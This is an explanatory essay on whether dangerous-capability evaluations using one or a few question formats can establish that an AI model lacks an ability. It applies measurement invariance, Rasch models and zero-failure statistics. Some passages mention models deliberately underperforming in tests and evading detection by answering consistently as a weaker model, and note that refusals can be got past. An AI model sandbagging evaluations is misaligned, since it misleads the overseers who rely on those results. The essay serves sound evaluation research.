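# Whether capability evaluations with few question formats can show that an AI model lacks a capability

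## What it means to say a model lacks a capability

Developers of AI models, and some governments, test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as writing malware or growing a dangerous virus. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation does this for a hazardous ability. Low scores on these evaluations matter as much as high ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's method in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect that the evaluations will typically be used to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse, which makes misuse implausible and added safeguards unnecessary.

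Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 multiple-choice questions about hazardous microbiology, each with four options. Random guessing would get about 50 right, and the model gets 53. Someone on the team then writes that the model lacks this knowledge.

That sentence may well be true, but the score supports it only if a model with the knowledge would have done better on this test, with these instructions, these answer options and this method of extracting answers. The sentence is also vague, because the team member has named only the ability. A full absence claim is the claim that a model lacks a stated ability, at a stated level, for users with stated resources.

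### What goes into a test

Test results don't show an ability directly. Psychologists infer it from scores and call it the construct, the thing a test is supposed to measure. Someone has to choose the tasks that represent it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiner shows him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his answers are evidence about that ability only to the extent that Yuan vases resemble Ming ones.

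Evaluators deliberately avoid testing hazardous abilities directly, because success could mean creating a real pathogen. They instead use a proxy task, which is a safer or cheaper substitute for the hazardous one. Shah and colleagues describe a suite of tasks they believe is representative of potential misuse. They define a threshold of ability at which misuse could occur and map it to a score on that suite.

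A model's score also depends on the software around it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. It builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks progress through the task. Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training. Harding and Sharadin define the model very narrowly. They treat even the tokenizer, which cuts text into the chunks that a model processes, as part of the test conditions, along with the rule for picking each next chunk of output. On that view, two evaluators can test the same model under quite different conditions and both report their scores honestly.

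Another factor is the question format, the way a task is posed and answered. Much can change with the format, as an example from baking illustrates. Baking soda reacts with the acid in buttermilk and releases carbon dioxide, which makes a cake rise.

| Question format | The item | What the model needs besides the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which gas makes a batter of baking soda and buttermilk rise: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide, (D) hydrogen? | To give the letter of the right option; a guess succeeds one time in four |
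| Fill-in | Baking soda and buttermilk make a batter rise by releasing ____. | To produce the term in a form that the scorer accepts |
| Open-ended answer | Explain why a cake may rise poorly if the cook replaces the buttermilk with plain milk. | To apply the fact and write an explanation that a grader will pass |
| Multi-turn dialogue | A user complains of a flat cake and answers the model's questions until they find the cause. | To ask for the right details and keep hold of them |
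| Agent task with tools | The model gets a folder of recipes and a file editor, and must correct every recipe that will not rise. | To plan, search, edit files and recover from mistakes |

All five items draw on the same chemistry, but a model could answer the multiple-choice item and then fail to correct the recipes. A model could also explain the chemistry well but fail the multiple-choice item because it never outputs a letter that the harness recognises. In test theory, the property that would make scores from different formats comparable is called measurement invariance.

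### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in linguistics in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Limits on memory, attention or movement can make performance fall short of competence. For example, infants drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. Any test that depended on fine control of the hands would have found no sign that they know about gravity.

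Some obstacles particular to language models come from extra demands that a task makes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss the difficulty models have had in counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to single letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception and draw no strong conclusion from it about the model's reasoning. For someone assessing a hazard, however, the important question is how easily a user can get around the limit, for instance by putting spaces between the letters.

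An evaluator can also measure the extra demands. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines three scores for the same task. "Natural" capability is the success rate with no help. "Intrinsic" capability is the success rate when the evaluator supplies correct results for the steps that the task depends on, and "resilience" capability is the rate when those results are false. In the recipe task, an evaluator could give the model a correct list of the recipes that contain baking soda. If the model then fixes them all, its earlier failure came from searching the folder and is little evidence about its knowledge of chemistry. This method can only remove the demands that the evaluator has thought to list.

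Scores also depend on how the prompt is written. Harding and Sharadin point to two familiar changes that raise scores on many tasks while the model stays the same: adding a few worked examples and having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A failure on a single item may have a more trivial cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability in the output, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that extracts the answer, and therefore treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

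Limits on what a system can output can make it look stranger than it is. Some image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they may label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which people find absurd, because they cannot output "grey stripes on a swirl". Firestone reports that when he and a colleague gave people a similarly restricted list, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. A multiple-choice test restricts a language model in a similar way, though the restriction may also help the model, since the right answer is among the options.

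Refusal is a different obstacle, and a common one when questions are hazardous. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this training changes how often a model attempts a task but not how often its real attempts succeed. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get past it. They therefore propose that evaluators discard every response that is not an attempt and score the rest. If a model declined 180 of our 200 questions, the other 20 would be weak evidence for any conclusion. They also acknowledge a problem with the proposal. If training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say that the model had lost the ability,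 yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

The effect of refusals on the score depends on the harness. If the harness marks refusals as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores zero, which is at least a sign that something other than guessing produced the score. If the harness instead picks whichever of the four letters the model rates as most probable, the same model may score near 50 out of 200, like a model that lacks the knowledge.

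Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot. A model may have an ability but give worse answers in a test than elsewhere, because something in its training favours a low score under test conditions. Evaluators cannot distinguish this from a lack of knowledge by the score alone.

### Why a success and a failure differ in weight

The usual working notion of ability explains why these obstacles all bear harder on one conclusion than on the other. In the version that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most people in machine learning, a model *M* can do a task φ if and only if

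there is some set of conditions *B* in which *M* reliably does φ.

An evaluator can show that a model has the ability by finding one such *B*, but showing that the model lacks it requires ruling out every such *B*, across all the prompts, tools and formats that anyone might use. The developer with 200 multiple-choice questions has tried only one of those formats.

So one success shows that a model has an ability, but one failure does not show that it lacks it. Not every right answer counts as a success, though. A single right answer out of four options is very weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and outputs words at random. It will eventually produce any given right answer, but nobody would credit it with abilities. A model may also have memorised the answers or used shortcuts that happen to work on the test items. Harding and Sharadin therefore count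 only outputs best explained as directed at the task, which the evaluator can check by changing the input. The answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "plus" replaces the sign. Reliable success of this kind under one set of conditions shows an ability. A single run may be enough for a long agent task, where luck is hardly a possible explanation.

Whether a model has only memorised its answers matters less when an evaluation is about harm. Memorisation is enough for tasks the model has seen before, and a dangerous recipe is still dangerous if the model has learnt it by heart.

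*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A model that succeeds with one odd prompt in a thousand would fail this definition but might pass one based on best-case performance. Average performance is a sensible measure for a product, but it is the wrong one for a hazard because an attacker chooses the prompt and can keep using one that works.

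A similar choice arises over how often a model must succeed on a single problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, sorts problems by the probability that a model solves them with a given amount of computation. Success is practically impossible below a tiny bound ε and reliable above a threshold δ. Between the two, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. "Cannot do it" might mean below ε or merely below δ. A user who can easily retry and can recognise a right answer may get what they want from a model in the middle range.

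Failure can still be evidence that a model lacks a capability. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the question as a search for the best explanation, so a failure counts against an ability to the extent that no other explanation accounts for it equally well. Researchers can rule out some of these other explanations. For example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks this attempt makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

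He finds a comparable case among machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Sharper human eyesight could not explain the gap, and people and networks chose between the same two labels. The failure looks like a missing competence, but only in those networks with that training, so the result does not carry over to networks of other designs.

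### Three claims of absence

People who say that a model lacks a capability may mean one of three things, and the evidence they need differs enormously.

The strongest version is the absolute claim that no elicitation, by anyone, would reveal the ability. This negates the definition above, and it depends on what counts as elicitation. A prompt that contains the answer would let almost any model "succeed", and enough training could create the ability from scratch. *The Master Key Hypothesis* draws the line at training. It calls an ability latent if prompting, or direct steering of the model's internal processing, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training. Harding and Sharadin agree that a model with further training is strictly a new model. But they add that if the further training needed is very small compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence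 that the ability was already there. So even the absolute claim has unclear borderline cases, and no finite list of tests could establish it alone.

A weaker claim is that no user with a specified set of resources could get the model to show the ability.

A claim about what people can do with a model has to specify their skill, time and money, and whether they have a chat window or a copy of the model itself. It is as much about the users as the model. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone. Conversely, if a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the ability but the filtered product would not. Real filters miss some harmful outputs, and someone who stole a copy of the model could use it without the filter.

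Testers can at least get closer to establishing a claim of this kind by acting as users. Shah and colleagues describe a simple argument that if the developer's own staff cannot cause proxy harm with the model, outsiders will not cause actual harm. They call this argument naive as it stands, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Researchers disagree about whether evaluations can ever set a reliable upper limit on what such a person could achieve.

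The weakest claim is that the model scored below a threshold on a particular proxy. If it answered 53 questions correctly and the threshold was, say, 100, this describes only its test result. The result supports a claim about ability only if there is reason to think that users who could do the hazardous task with this model would also have got it to score above 100.

In the example, the team member's sentence reads like the absolute claim, the evidence establishes the claim about the score, and deciding to release the model without safeguards requires the claim about users. Whether a few question formats can show that a model lacks a capability therefore depends on which claim is meant. One format is enough to report a score, but testing more formats would never prove the absolute claim. For the claim about users with stated resources, it depends on how a different format would have changed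 the result and how hard the testers tried compared with how hard those users would try.

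## How test theory checks that different formats measure the same thing

Suppose the developer with 200 multiple-choice questions on microbiology rewrites them all as open-ended questions, and the model's score drops. The new version may measure a different ability, or it may measure the same knowledge with harder questions. Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, mostly to compare men with women or one country with another. Their methods also apply to question formats, with some changes.

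### The definition of measurement invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition that much of this work uses. Scores X are measurement invariant if

F(X | ability, condition) = F(X | ability)

where F is the distribution of the scores and the bar means "given". Once an analyst knows a test-taker's ability, knowing the condition as well does not improve the prediction of the score. Meredith had conditions such as sex, race and age in mind, but he noted that their exact nature is immaterial. Here the condition is the question format.

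Raw scores from the developer's two versions cannot satisfy this definition, because a model with the same ability can get different scores on them. A model that only guesses gets about 50 right in multiple choice, but close to zero when it has to write the answer.

The definition also covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Suppose models of a certain ability average 90 right answers in both formats, and the developer's threshold is 100. If their scores have a standard deviation of 5 in one format and 15 in the other, about 2% of these models will cross the threshold in the first format and about 25% in the second. Meredith makes the same point about hiring, where equally qualified applicants have different chances of getting the job if scores vary more in one group than in another. He also defined a weaker property, which requires only that the average and spread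 of scores at each level of ability stay the same across conditions.

To check whether the definition holds, analysts need a model that connects ability to scores.

### The factor model and its four steps

The usual choice is a straight line:

score in format f = intercept_f + loading_f × ability + error_f

Ability here is a factor, an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from how scores rise and fall together across test-takers. If average ability is set at zero, the intercept is the expected score of an average test-taker. The loading is the number of points each additional unit of ability adds to the score. The error is everything else that affects the score.

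Suppose the multiple-choice version has an intercept of 120, the open-ended version has an intercept of 40, and both have a loading of 25. A model of average ability would get about 120 questions right in multiple choice and about 40 in open-ended form. With a threshold of 100, it would pass only the multiple-choice version.

A single total per format is too little to estimate all these numbers, so analysts write one equation for each item and fit a series of models, each stricter than the last. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* describes the usual sequence for groups of people, which the table below restates for formats.

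| Step | What the analyst sets equal across formats | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which items belong to which factor | The formats measure different abilities, or measure them through different items |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | An extra unit of ability raises scores more in one format |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Test-takers of equal ability score higher on average in one format |
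| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Scores are noisier in one format at the same ability |

If the configural model fits badly, the analyst stops there. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that scores then cannot be compared. Passing the metric step, which tests for equal loadings, allows only some comparisons. According to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, it is enough for comparing how factors correlate, while the scalar step also tests whether the items are equally difficult.

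A claim that a model lacks a capability is about its level of ability, so a developer who applies one format's threshold to another format needs equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, or a correction for the difference in intercepts. If the decision depends on a single model's score, the size of the errors also matters. Wu, Li and Zumbo go further and treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs at all.

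Meredith's own example fails at the last two steps. He analysed scores on 12 cognitive tests from 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. A model in which every sex difference came from the underlying abilities did not fit. Some differences were specific to single tests, such as the one on subtraction and multiplication. Men also did better on the general information test than their abilities predicted, which Meredith attributed to their having had more education.

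The analyst judges each step by comparing the model's fit before and after adding the new equalities. Extra equalities never improve the fit, and a chi-squared test checks whether they worsen it by more than chance would. In a large sample, the test also flags differences too small to matter, so analysts look at fit indices too. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts a step if the CFI changes by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015, but acknowledges that researchers do not agree on the best indices or limits.

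*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that published psychology studies rarely include these checks and that violations of measurement invariance are frequent.

### When the same test-takers answer in both formats

The four steps were designed for comparing separate groups, but an evaluator comparing formats will normally give both versions to the same models, so the two sets of answers are not independent. For example, a model that has read a lot about one bacterium will tend to do well on the question about it in either format. To account for this, the repeated-measures version of the method puts both formats in one analysis, with an ability factor for each, and allows the errors on matching questions to correlate. The analyst then adds the equalities in the same order as before.

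Researchers use this design when they test people twice. *Validation of the Multicultural Personality Questionnaire Short Form (MPQ-SF)* analysed 519 participants, 390 of whom took part on both occasions. The questionnaire's emotional stability scale passed the test of equal loadings (p = .564) but failed the test of equal intercepts (p < .001). So people with the same emotional stability gave different average answers to some items on the two occasions. The CFI fell by 0.025, from .949 to .924, which is well over the limit of 0.010. The RMSEA rose by only 0.009, so an analyst using that index alone would have accepted the equal intercepts.

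*Data Harmonization* (Tyrell et al., 2019) comes closer to the problem of formats because it examines invariance across different assessments of the same construct during adolescence.

When the same models answer in both formats, their ability is the same both times, so a difference in average score must come from the format. When two separate groups get different averages, the groups may differ in ability or the items may work differently for them, and analysts need further assumptions to separate the two explanations. The inference from the same test-takers holds only if answering one version does not help with the other. People may remember an option they saw in the multiple-choice version, but a language model that starts each question in a fresh session has no access to the other version.

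The main difficulty is finding enough test-takers, because factor models usually need hundreds. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of these are variants of very few original models. They also point out that researchers have not settled what the population of language models is, or what a representative sample of it would look like.

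### What a correlation leaves out

An evaluator can calculate how strongly scores in two formats correlate even with only a few dozen models. Classical test theory distinguishes several ways two tests can agree. It splits each score into random error and a true score, the average the test-taker would get over endless repetitions.

- Parallel tests give every test-taker the same true score and have equally large errors.
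- Tau-equivalent tests give every test-taker the same true score, but one may be noisier than the other.
- Congeneric tests have true scores that lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, so one test may be much harder, or may spread the test-takers out more.

In all three cases the true scores correlate perfectly. The two versions with intercepts of 120 and 40 are congeneric, and every model gets 80 fewer questions right on the open-ended one. You can't detect this difference from the correlation, because shifting every score by the same number doesn't change the correlation.

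Observed scores correlate less well than true scores because both contain error. If an analyst knows each test's reliability, the share of its variance that is not error, a standard correction estimates the correlation between the true scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For an observed correlation of 0.72 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.75), or 0.93. This means the two formats rank test-takers in nearly the same order after correcting for measurement error. The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the first reliability were estimated at 0.60 instead, the formula would give 1.07, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

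Across a sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones, two formats could also correlate highly even if they measured rather different abilities, because the large models tend to do better on nearly everything. Sühr and colleagues warn that correlations between benchmarks might reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to deal with this. The researcher measures at least two abilities with at least two methods and compares all the correlations. Here is an invented matrix for microbiology and programming, with reliabilities in brackets.

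| | Microbiology, multiple choice | Microbiology, open-ended | Programming, multiple choice | Programming, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Microbiology, open-ended | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Programming, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Programming, open-ended | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | (0.85) |

If the tests mainly measured the two abilities, the highest correlations would be between the two microbiology tests and between the two programming tests, but these are only 0.50 and 0.45. Tests of different abilities in the same format correlate at 0.60 and 0.55, so a model's multiple-choice score in microbiology predicts its multiple-choice score in programming better than it predicts its open-ended score in microbiology. This is method variance, or differences in scores that come from how something was measured. An evaluator who had only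 the two microbiology tests might have taken 0.50 as a sign that they agreed reasonably well.

Factor analysis can put a number on such effects by adding a separate factor for each format:

score = intercept + loading × ability + format loading × format factor + error

The multiple-choice factor would capture whatever makes some AI models good at choosing among options in any subject. The analyst can check whether the statistical model fits worse without this factor. *Analyzing True Change in Longitudinal Multitrait-Multimethod Studies* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2010) extended this kind of statistical model to repeated measurements of depression and anxiety in children, so that researchers can analyse change for each method separately. The format factor captures only differences between test-takers. If open-ended questions are harder for every AI model by the same amount, the effect goes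 into the intercept, and neither the matrix nor the format factor will show it.

### The difficulty shift

A change in how hard the same content is when only the format changes is a difficulty shift. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows how much damage it can do to an absence claim. The model places test-takers and items on one scale and gives the probability of a right answer as

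P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. Suppose a question has difficulty −1 in multiple-choice form and 3 in open-ended form. A model with ability 0 answers the multiple-choice version correctly 73% of the time and the open-ended version 5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for five models.

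| Ability | Multiple choice, difficulty −1 | Open-ended, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

The five AI models rank in the same order on both formats. The Rasch model uses the logarithm of the odds in place of each percentage. On that scale, the two sets of results correlate perfectly and differ by exactly 4 for every AI model. The raw percentages correlate at 0.79 rather than 1 only because the curve relating them to the log-odds flattens near 0% and 100%. A researcher studying these AI models would be right to conclude that the two formats measure the same ability.

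Suppose an evaluator runs only the open-ended version on the model with ability 0, sees a score of 5% and reports that the model lacks the knowledge. If the evaluator assumed that the open-ended questions were as easy as the multiple-choice ones, they would estimate its ability at about −4 instead of 0. The model will usually fail when someone needs it to write out a whole answer. But someone who already has several candidate answers can ask it a multiple-choice question, and will get the right answer about three times in four.

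If a claim that a model lacks an ability is based on one format but meant to cover another, it therefore needs evidence that the two formats are equally difficult, or an estimate of the difference in difficulty. With an estimate of 4, the evaluator could work back from 5% on the open-ended questions to an ability of 0 and predict the 73% in the other format. The estimate has to come from models that have answered in both formats, including some that have the ability, because models that fail every question in both can't be used to estimate the difference.

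A known shift in difficulty between formats can also make a null result more useful, because failure on the easier format implies failure on the harder one, provided the evaluator has correctly identified the easier format and the AI model follows the usual pattern. For example, under the Rasch model, an AI model with ability −4 would pass the multiple-choice version about 5% of the time and the open-ended version less than 0.1% of the time.

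The Rasch model does not account for guessing on multiple-choice questions. With four options, adding a guessing floor of 25% raises the 73% to about 80%, and the AI model with ability −4 would score about 29%, close to chance. Near the floor, large differences in ability produce small differences in score, so the evaluator needs many more questions to tell weak models apart.

The shift may also vary from question to question. Test theorists check for this variation, called differential item functioning, by comparing whether test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* treats a failure at the scalar step as a sign of differential item functioning. Item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, offers a second way to test invariance. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis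 and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

An average shift is misleading when questions shift by different amounts. Suppose two questions both have difficulty −1 in multiple choice, and in open-ended form the difficulty of the first rises by 2 and that of the second by 6. The average shift is still 4. A model with ability 0 would pass the first question 27% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time. Its average is about 14%, almost three times the 5% predicted from the average shift. Meredith suspected that biased items usually draw on another ability that the test's makers did not mean to measure. In the open-ended version, that might be the ability to organise a long answer, which would matter more for a question about a laboratory procedure than for one about the name of a toxin.

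### Format as a source of variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, takes another approach. It treats a score as one draw from all the scores that the same test-taker might have got with other items, graders or occasions, and estimates how much each of these contributes to the variance. If an evaluator includes format, a simple version is:

score = overall average + model + format + model × format + error

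The format term is the change in difficulty that all models share. The model × format term is how much more some models gain than others from a change of format. This difference can be large enough to change the models' ranking, as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found for bias in three small models.

Suppose the variance between models is 60, the variance between formats is 75, the model × format variance is 15, and there are enough questions to ignore the error. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can ignore the variance between formats, because it affects all models equally. With one format, the share of variance that reflects real differences between models is then 60 / (60 + 15), or 0.80. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is above a fixed level has to include the variance between formats, which lowers the share to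 60 / (60 + 15 + 75), or 0.40. The same test can therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. Averaging over three formats divides both the format variance and the model × format variance by three, which raises the two shares to 0.92 and 0.67.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies test theory to language models. In a safety test where other AI models judged the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, most of the variance came from the choice of questions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions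 of the prompt. Such estimates help an evaluator decide whether to add questions, prompts or judges.

The calculations also show why a larger test does not make up for using only one format. Adding questions reduces the variance from the choice of questions but not the variance from other choices. Messing's simulations show this for prompts and judges. As the number of items grows, the usual 95% confidence intervals shrink and contain the true value less often. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who goes from 200 multiple-choice questions to 20,000 gets a much more precise multiple-choice score but learns nothing about other formats.

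Messing did not, however, treat format as a source of variance. His method assumes that all versions of a prompt measure the same construct, so he keeps the answer format fixed and advises treating a change of format as a separate part of the design. Generalizability theory assumes what the configural step of the factor model tests. It also works best when the conditions in a study resemble a random sample of the conditions that matter, which is plausible for questions drawn from a large pool but less so for the few formats an evaluator had ready.

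### Why one model may not follow the pattern

All the methods so far estimate what is typical of a population, but a claim that a capability is absent usually concerns one new model. If open-ended questions are 4 units harder for 99 models and 8 units harder for one, the average shift is 4.04, and the analysis will probably not detect a problem. Using that average for the exceptional model would badly underestimate its ability.

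Meredith also pointed out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once the analyst also divides them by age. Different items may also be good indicators of the same construct in different individuals, and *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2007) discusses a proposal for dealing with this. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) treats as a separate problem whether a model of differences between people also describes variation within one person.

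Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between language models. They note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's overall score even if its chemistry is poor. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions could distort a comparison of formats in the same way. A developer's newest model may also be more capable than every model used to estimate the difficulty shift, so the estimate would have to hold outside the range of the data.

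Person-fit statistics look for test-takers who do not follow the pattern. They compare each of a test-taker's answers with the probability that the model assigns to it. Take someone with ability 0 and five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Under the Rasch model, the chance of passing exactly the three easiest items is about one in five. The chance of failing the two easiest and passing the other three is about one in 2,000, though both patterns give a total of three. A common statistic is the average, over all items, of

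(result − P)² / (P × (1 − P))

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It should be near 1. The ordinary pattern gives 0.4 and the strange one gives 4.2. Five items are too few for a firm verdict, but over a long test a value like 4.2 would be a clear warning that the total score does not describe this test-taker's ability.

An evaluator can make the same comparison across formats. If a model's multiple-choice results put its ability at 0 and the difficulty shift is 4, it should pass about 5 out of 100 open-ended questions. If the answers are independent, the probability of it passing none is below 1%. If it did pass none, the evaluator would look for something that affects this model's open-ended answers in particular, such as refusals or a grading fault.

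Person-fit statistics can only detect inconsistency, though. A model that fails every question has a perfectly consistent record, and so does one that deliberately answers as a weaker model would. If it answers this way in every format, its statistics will look normal.

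## What a run of failures can show, and why the number of formats matters

When a model fails every question, the number of failures is still informative. If a developer writes 300 open-ended questions on microbiology, a model that can answer even a few per cent of such questions is very unlikely to get them all wrong.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If the questions are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants the largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

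upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gets 0 of 300 questions right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of getting at least one answer right.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who report no complications, but only for more than 30 patients. With 10 cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. With two cases, it gives 150%, which is impossible.

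*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would produce no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the trial hardly helps anyone choose between them.

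The bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. Winkler and his co-authors show that someone with reasonable prior beliefs about the new agent, based on the old one, would put the 95% limit at 0.11%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several of these bounds, as a developer might by multiplying the limits for each stage of making a weapon.

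An upper bound of 1% on a model's success rate can still be too high if the capability is hazardous. If a model succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Why multiple choice needs a different test

The rule of three doesn't work for multiple choice because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Failure on such a test means scoring close to chance, and the evaluator has to decide how close a score must be to count as failure.

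A score that isn't significantly different from chance doesn't show that the model was guessing, though people often conclude that it does. With 20 questions and four options each, guessing gives 5 right answers on average. A score of 8 isn't significantly higher, because a guesser does at least that well about 10% of the time. But a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest would score 8 on average. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found this kind of mistake in almost all of 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect".

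*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. Equivalence testing instead checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher chooses an upper and a lower limit in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one against each. If both tests are significant, the researcher concludes that the true difference lies between the limits.

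An evaluator who is worried only about hidden knowledge can test the upper limit alone, which Lakens calls a test for inferiority. The model that got 53 out of 200 right scored 26.5%. If the developer had set the margin at 10 percentage points above chance, the limit would be 35%. A model with a true rate of 35% would score 53 or lower less than 1% of the time, so the result rules out a rate that high. With a margin of 5 points, the limit would be 30%, and a model at that limit would score 53 or lower about 16% of the time, so the same result would not rule out a true rate of 30%.

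The lower limit is also useful. A model that got only 25 of the 200 questions right would be about four standard deviations below chance, which would almost certainly mean that it had some way of telling right answers from wrong ones or that the scoring was faulty.

The table shows roughly how many four-option questions an evaluator needs for the one-sided test at the 5% level, if the model is guessing and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of passing the test. The middle column is calculated as if a model knows some answers outright and guesses evenly among the options on the rest.

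| Margin above chance | Share of answers known at the limit | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 13% | 130 |
| 5 points | 7% | 500 |
| 2 points | 3% | 3,000 |

Open-ended questions are more efficient than multiple choice if the model can't guess the answers. If a model got none of 200 open-ended questions right, that would put its success rate below 1.5%. A score of 53 out of 200 in multiple choice only shows that the model knows less than about 9% of the answers.

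The margin should depend on what matters in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important change because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent would be the smallest amount that helps the users in question. Lakens suggests that psychologists without such a standard can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a smaller test would give the developer a wider margin.

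Developers may also not state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precision to save memory) performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance.

### When questions share a format

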